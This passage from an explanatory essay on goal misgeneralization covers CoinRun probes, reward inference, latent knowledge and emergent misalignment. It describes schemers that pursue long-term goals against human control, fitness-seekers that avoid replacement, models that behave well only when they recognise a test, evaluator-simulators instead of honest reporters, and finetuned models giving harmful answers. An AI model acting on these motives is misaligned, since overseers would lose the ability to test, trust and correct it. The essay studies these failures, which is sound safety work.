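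The advantage was less consistent in harder tasks, where an approximate version of the method chose from 20 ready-made environments. Scores were scaled so that random behavior got 0 and the expert got 100. Rewards learned from the chosen environments led to better scores than rewards learned from random ones in a continuous maze (71 to 53) and for a simulated swimmer (69 to 53). For two other simulated bodies, the random choice did slightly better (56 to 52 and 40 to 35), though these gaps are within the margin of error. Watching more runs in a single maze did not help significantly.

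Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why extra data from one environment may not help. They ask how much the expert's best policy changes when the reward is altered in a particular direction. If the policy doesn't change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part of the reward. On the standard levels of CoinRun, for example, the agent always gets the coin and reaches the right end together, so only the sum of their values matters. Raising the coin's value and lowering the right end's by the same amount therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

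The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that gives the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the error when the learner applies the estimated reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain however many rounds are run.

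Environments can also differ in how much they reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two layouts in which feedback from the first is enough to learn a reward that works in both, while feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that causes failures in the first. An experimenter with time for only one test should therefore choose its environment carefully.

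These methods need a list of features the reward might depend on, or of states that might have value. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the features and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. A trained network may fall far short in a carefully designed maze unlike any it has seen.

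### How far a passed probe supports prediction

Suppose the spectator's agent turns back for the coin in all 300 test levels where the coin is behind it. This is strong evidence against "move right". If she drew the levels at random from a generator, she can also conclude that the agent would fail in fewer than about 1 percent of the levels this generator produces. This estimate doesn't apply to levels with two coins, or with a coin in a place the generator never uses. To extend her conclusion to those levels, she has to assume that the differences don't change how the agent behaves, and the 300 successes alone can't justify this assumption.

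If someone had tested Mini and colleagues' maze agent only with cheese near its usual region, they would have overestimated how reliably the agent fetches cheese.

Another goal may also fit the results of every probe so far, as "reach the nearest round yellow thing" fits those of every test that only moves the coin. Friedl and colleagues call an environment ambiguous between two goals if an agent's behavior in it can't distinguish them, and they prove in general terms that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralization. The training levels and all the probes, taken together, can be ambiguous in the same way. Each probe reduces the ambiguity only between the goals it separates.

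Large sets of probes have the same limitation. The 276 pairs of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* differed only in color and shape, so we learn little from them about whether an agent would prefer a large object to a small one. Any inference from probes also assumes that the agent does not act differently because it recognizes a test, which is safe for a CoinRun network but not for some language models.

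Finally, once designers train an agent on a probe, they can no longer use that probe to test what goal the agent learned. If they add levels with the coin behind the start to the training set, success in such levels will show that training worked there, but not whether the agent learned "reach the coin" or a rule that covers only the coin positions it has practiced. To test that, they need a new kind of situation.

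Repeated testing can make a probe less reliable even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the designers test each agent on ten levels where a right-runner catches the coin by accident 55 percent of the time, and keep only an agent that catches all ten. A single right-runner has a 0.25 percent chance of passing, but if they train 100 right-runners, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 percent. Testing that agent on ten new levels would probably reveal that it is a right-runner. New levels of the same kind are less useful if the designers kept adjusting the training method until its agents passed, because they may have found a method that works only for this kind of level.

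### When only a few rival goals are plausible

One reply is that these limits matter little in practice. No finite number of tests can rule out every conceivable goal, but a network trained by ordinary methods has probably learned one of a few. If the spectator can list those few, a small number of probes will be enough. For a list of n goals, she needs at most n − 1 probes, provided that she has a good probe for each comparison and the agent acts reliably.

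Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) support this reply with a theorem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They look for a "driver's test", a short set of questions a person can use to check any robot. The test only has to establish that every policy that is best for the robot's goal is also best for the person's, which is the same condition that makes a level non-distinguishing. It doesn't have to identify the robot's goal. They prove that if the person can construct the test environments, observing the robot's policy in two of them can be enough to verify this condition across an infinite family of environments.

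The theorem assumes that the robot chooses optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. The features may be complicated, but they must include everything the robot's reward depends on. If they include "coin" and "right end" but not "yellow", the theorem provides no protection against an agent that pursues yellow things. Brown and colleagues also show that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only ask the robot which action it would take. The spectator is close to this position because she sees individual moves rather than the probabilities behind them. An agent that makes a serious error once in a million moves will probably pass a test of a thousand.

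The list of rivals also limits how confident she can become. Suppose that before any probe she gives "move right" a probability of 0.60, "reach the coin" 0.35, and all other goals together 0.05. The agent then passes every probe that separates the coin from the right end. If all the other goals would have passed too, the probability of the coin goal is

$$\frac{0.35}{0.35+0.05} = 0.875$$

Another hundred probes of the same kind will leave the probability at 0.875, so at this stage she gains more from thinking of a new rival. If she can think of a probe that rules out half of the remaining 0.05, the probability rises to about 0.93.

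How much to trust the reply therefore depends on how well people can list the rival goals. They did fairly well in CoinRun, where "coin", "wall" and "move right" were all obvious candidates and two changes to the levels separated them. They did worse in the second maze experiment. They listed the features they saw in the picture, color and shape, but many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained seemed to rely on a single color grid.

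The spectator doesn't need a list if she can draw test levels from the same source as the levels the agent will meet later. She can measure how often the agent gets the coin on the test levels and use that rate as her prediction, whatever the agent's goal is. She needs to reason about rival goals when she can't sample the later situations in advance, because they are too rare to turn up in a test or because nobody knows yet what they will be.

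## The same problem in language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. They then *finetune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as code that passes its tests. A developer with a long record of the model's good answers is in much the same position as the spectator. She can see that the model serves users well in the situations she recorded, but not what it will do when serving the user and passing the tests require different actions.

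The symmetry argument doesn't depend on mazes or coins, so it applies to language models whenever two goals have the same best actions throughout training. It is harder to tell whether two goals meet this condition in language models than in those environments, because the training situations are too varied to list and the goals are less clearly defined than "coin" and "right end".

### Different motives behind the same reward

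In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, a way to reason about which motives training is likely to produce. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a piece of computation that influences what an AI does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so applying the model means looking for the patterns whose effects on behavior in training would best preserve their own influence.

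To answer this, one draws a graph of what the AI's actions can cause. For an agent that learns to write code, a simplified version is a chain:

code that passes the tests → reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern has influence in deployment → long-term effects, such as power

A pattern that aims at any link in this chain can earn full reward, because in training each link leads to the next. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, groups the possible motives by where their aim lies in the graph. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence in deployment (the AI's use for real work), for its own sake. *Schemers* want something further along, and seek influence only as a means to it. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives from the start of the chain, such as making tests pass and telling users what they like to hear.

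Suppose one of the tests is faulty and expects a wrong answer. An agent of any of these kinds will give that answer if it can work out what the test expects, while an agent that only wants to give the user working code will lose the reward. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the intended goal was one of the tied goals, but here the tie may be only among unintended goals. One proposed remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting such flaws is acceptable, so that a well-meaning agent can earn nearly as much reward as the others.

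The motives should lead to different behavior in other situations. In Redwood Research's proposed "honest test", developers truthfully offer the agent control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

| Motive | Predicted response to an honest test | Predicted behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar opportunity competently | Familiar habits, less coherent in unusual conditions |
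| Reward for the current task | Takes the reward, if it believes the offer | Unclear; it may act as if it were still in training |
| Influence in deployment | Declines, in order to stay in use | Avoids being replaced; may seek lasting power if it can get it |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | Declines, for the same reason | Pursues the long-term goal, possibly at the expense of human control |

Some motives are tied even more closely. An agent might care about the reward for a whole task or only about the *return* of its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

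$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end of the task and there is no discounting, every action has a return equal to that reward, and the two motives lead to the same actions. Redwood Research expects an agent that cares only about its current action to be less dangerous, because taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible.

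This argument is about what training could favor, not what it has been measured to produce. Because the motives earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". For example, a schemer has to take the extra step of reasoning from its long-term goal to the usefulness of reward. Redwood Research suggests that this step might weaken because training never uses it. Like the claims about simple goals, this is a claim about inductive bias and would need the same kind of evidence.

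Critics object that the model leaves out how an AI may change its goals by reflecting on them. The model's proponents accept that such reflection might be the main source of an AI's motives. They compare it to culture, which explains much of human motivation that natural selection does not. Critics also object that the model ignores the path by which a motive arises. That path can affect the result, as it did for the maze agents that still preferred blue diamonds after training on red crosses.

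The claim that all these motives produce the same behavior also requires that only one way of behaving earns the most reward. If several tie, a schemer and a fitness-seeker might choose differently among them, and their training records could help tell them apart. Redwood Research also acknowledges that real motives will probably be mixed, and that nobody knows how close training comes to selecting the highest-reward behavior.

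### Correct labels and honest answers

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. They leave out the programs too difficult for her, so every label is right. The model may learn to report whether a program is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both earn a perfect score in training, but they give different answers about a program with a bug too subtle for her to notice.

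Friedl and colleagues use this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A fact is *latent* for an evaluator who can't observe it directly. An agent is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. The main theorem has three conditions:

- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
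- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere.
- The training method is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The theorem is that such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof is that when the evaluator is always right, the two goals have the same best answers. The simulator is therefore among the agents that perform optimally, and an indifferent method could return any of them.

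Another theorem covers mistakes in the training labels. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 programs and wrongly approves 50 of them, all with the same kind of bug. If the model can predict these mistakes, it scores 10,000 by imitating her and 9,950 by being honest, so every agent that performs optimally is a simulator. Adding difficult programs with the engineer's labels would therefore teach the wrong goal, just as moving the coin would if the agent were rewarded for reaching the right end. If nothing in the programs predicted her 50 mistakes, the true answer would still be the best guess at her label, and the model would not lower its expected score by being honest.

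According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem proves this only for indifferent strategies, and indifference is a strong condition because it already implies that training might return the simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome. A network's inductive bias might strongly favor honest answers, but developers would need evidence before relying on it.

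Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. Without this assumption, the problem would probably be harder. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward.

Developers can look for a training method that isn't indifferent, but it has to distinguish honest agents from simulators. The method in the paper's example isn't indifferent because it stops only when the agent reaches a certain level of capability, but a simulator can reach that level too. Developers can also give feedback on the network's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. This is difficult because identifying what a network represents may not reveal its goal. In the maze networks, finding a cheese detector did not establish that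 the agent was pursuing cheese. Similarly, a network may contain both the true answer and a prediction of the engineer's answer.

The developers could also give the evaluator better tools. Neptune was latent for astronomers until one of them saw it through a telescope, and a program that finds bugs might similarly reveal bugs that were latent for the engineer. This reduces the number of questions she gets wrong, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

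Developers can use a held-out probe when they know something the evaluator doesn't. For example, they can plant bugs that the evaluator would miss in some programs, keep those programs out of training, and see whether the model reports the bugs. They cannot score such a probe on questions that nobody can answer.

### A narrow habit or a broad disposition

Training examples can also fit two ways of behaving when neither involves a clear goal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer was code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. As expected, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

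It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Across eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of its answers were *misaligned*, or harmful in ways its developers would not want, as judged by another language model. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50 percent. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, after the paper that first reported it, Betley's *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

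The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code when asked for code and a broad disposition to be an assistant that harms its users. Like the maze network that sometimes went for the cheese, the finetuned GPT-4o fits neither description well, since it answered most but not all of the open questions normally.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are diffuse and don't serve a particular goal. The distinction is reasonable, but both pose the same prediction problem.

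Inductive bias seems to have favored the broad disposition. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed before the result was known failed to predict it, which is a reason not to rely on intuition about which of two solutions a network will learn more readily.

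Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the users in the training examples ask for it, for example for educational purposes. They did not find similar misalignment, so the difference must come from the users' messages. They hypothesize that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from what the assistant writes.

### Passing ordinary tests and failing in familiar contexts

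*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones. The remedies reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the usual questions, but some of the models still gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the harmful training examples.

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned models on fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, mixed with normal recipes for other dishes. They then asked eight questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. A GPT-4o model trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. For a question about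 making quick money in the maritime industry, the rate was 4.3 percent. These answers weren't recipes, so the model had learned more than to poison fish dishes, but it gave misaligned answers only when the question was about fish or the sea.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks but is irrelevant to whether an answer is harmful. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the questions and over three training runs.

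| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | With the Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Betley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that at least 75 percent of the training examples had to be insecure code to cause emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used test questions in the Python format and still found some misalignment when 5 percent of the examples were insecure code. The earlier threshold therefore seems to depend on which questions the testers ask.

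Later training on good examples did not fully solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the ordinary tests but still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. GPT-4.1, when trained on examples in which users requested insecure code for education, also gave misaligned answers to test prompts containing cues from its training, so the conclusion that an educational context prevents misalignment was too broad.

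Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the one used in training could bring back misaligned answers, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

These results come from small, artificial finetuning experiments. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the remedies may still be worth using because they often reduce misaligned answers even when the cues are present. The pattern also appears with well-behaved training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that finetuning four models on such data increased misalignment on tests in the same domain. After training on privacy examples, a small Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2 percent of the privacy tests. Misalignment did not increase considerably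 on broad alignment tests.

### Which probes would have caught it

The ordinary questions were held-out probes, and none of the recipe model's 800 answers to them was misaligned. Its true rate of misaligned answers on those eight questions is very probably below about 0.4 percent, but this result is no evidence about its rate when the same questions mention a fishing trip.

A good CoinRun probe moves the coin and leaves the rest of the level as it was in training. The ordinary questions differed from the finetuning examples in subject, wording and format all at once, so they also removed the cue. A more informative probe keeps features of the training examples and changes only what the user is asking for. A model that learned to write insecure code should get questions about other subjects in a code format, as well as questions with no connection to code.

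To build such a probe, testers need to know what was in the training data and which of its features might act as cues. Dubiński and colleagues knew because they had created the data. A developer whose training data come from many sources may not know that a few percent of the examples are harmful, or that the harmful ones all mention fish. Testing a model trained on one mixture also doesn't show how a model trained on another will behave. On some questions, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code increased, although the average rate across questions rose.

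Testers who draw prompts from real use don't have to guess the cue. Suppose that 10 percent of requests (an invented figure) use the Python format and that the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3 percent of those. In a random sample of 300 requests, about 30 would have the cue, and the model would give misaligned answers to about 7. With 300 prompts that lack the cue, it would probably give one misaligned answer at most. The researchers measured the misalignment rates on questions they chose because they bring out misalignment, so a real sample would have to be larger.

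### What pretraining and instructions add

The CoinRun network started from random weights and learned about coins only from the game, and the spectator has no way to tell it that the coin is the goal. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before anyone rewards it, and a user can tell it the goal directly. This extra information can favor the intended goal even when the rewards don't, as it apparently did when users asked for insecure code.

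A stated goal doesn't always override other associations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a small grid and told it to reach a goal square. In one version, it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. It reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs.

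In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. With about 100 runs, this is too far from half to be chance, but the model might prefer that path for another reason. When the experimenters ran the same grids without the key, the model's routes often changed, which suggests that the key had some effect. The success rate was 71.4 percent with the key and 75.5 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

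Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not consistently suppress this association in favor of the goal in the prompt. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have led the model to treat keys as important. The result resembles the behavior of the keys-and-chests agent that collected surplus keys, but that agent's preference came from the training levels. Predicting the language model's behavior would require considering associations from text unrelated to the task.

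Pretraining can also add to the goals that might explain a model's training behavior. A CoinRun network can't be pursuing an evaluator's good opinion or its own future use because it has no concept of either, but a language model has been trained on text about both and could be pursuing them. The latent-knowledge problem and the behavioral selection model concern goals of this kind.

### When a model recognizes a test

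A language model may work out from a prompt that it is being tested. Redwood Research describes how this could affect fitness-seekers that also have other motives. Some might always act as if they were in training, whatever the evidence, so their behavior in tests would be a fairly good guide to their behavior in deployment. Others might give those other motives more weight the more confident they are that they have left training. Tests would then reveal little about those motives unless the model mistook them for deployment.

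Redwood Research sees some reason to expect the first kind, because an agent that mistakenly believes it has left training may slack off and lose reward. But this pressure could be weak, since an agent that is rarely confident that it has left training will seldom make this mistake. Like the rest of the analysis, this argument is about possible agents and doesn't show how often current models behave this way.

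Some invented numbers show how recognition would weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a model with the intended goal always passes, and a model with another goal passes only 10 percent of the time when it doesn't recognize the test. Without recognition, ten passes in a row favor the intended goal by ten billion to one. Now suppose that the model with the other goal recognizes each test with probability 0.8 and then behaves as intended. Its chance of passing a test is

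$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and its chance of passing all ten is about 0.14, so the same ten passes favor the intended goal by only about 7 to 1.

This assumes that the model recognizes each test independently. If the tests share a format that reveals either all of them or none, the other model passes all ten with a probability of about 0.8, and the ratio is only 1.25 to 1. Another thousand tests in that format would hardly change the ratio. Tests in different formats would be more useful, as would requests sampled from real use.

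Conditional misalignment can also lead a model to pass tests and answer badly elsewhere, even if it doesn't recognize the tests. The recipe model answered the ordinary questions well because they didn't mention fish. A tester who sees only good results can't tell whether the model has the intended disposition, the test lacked the cue for bad answers, or the model recognized the test. Adding cues from the training data to the test helps distinguish the first two, but a model that recognizes the test may still pass.
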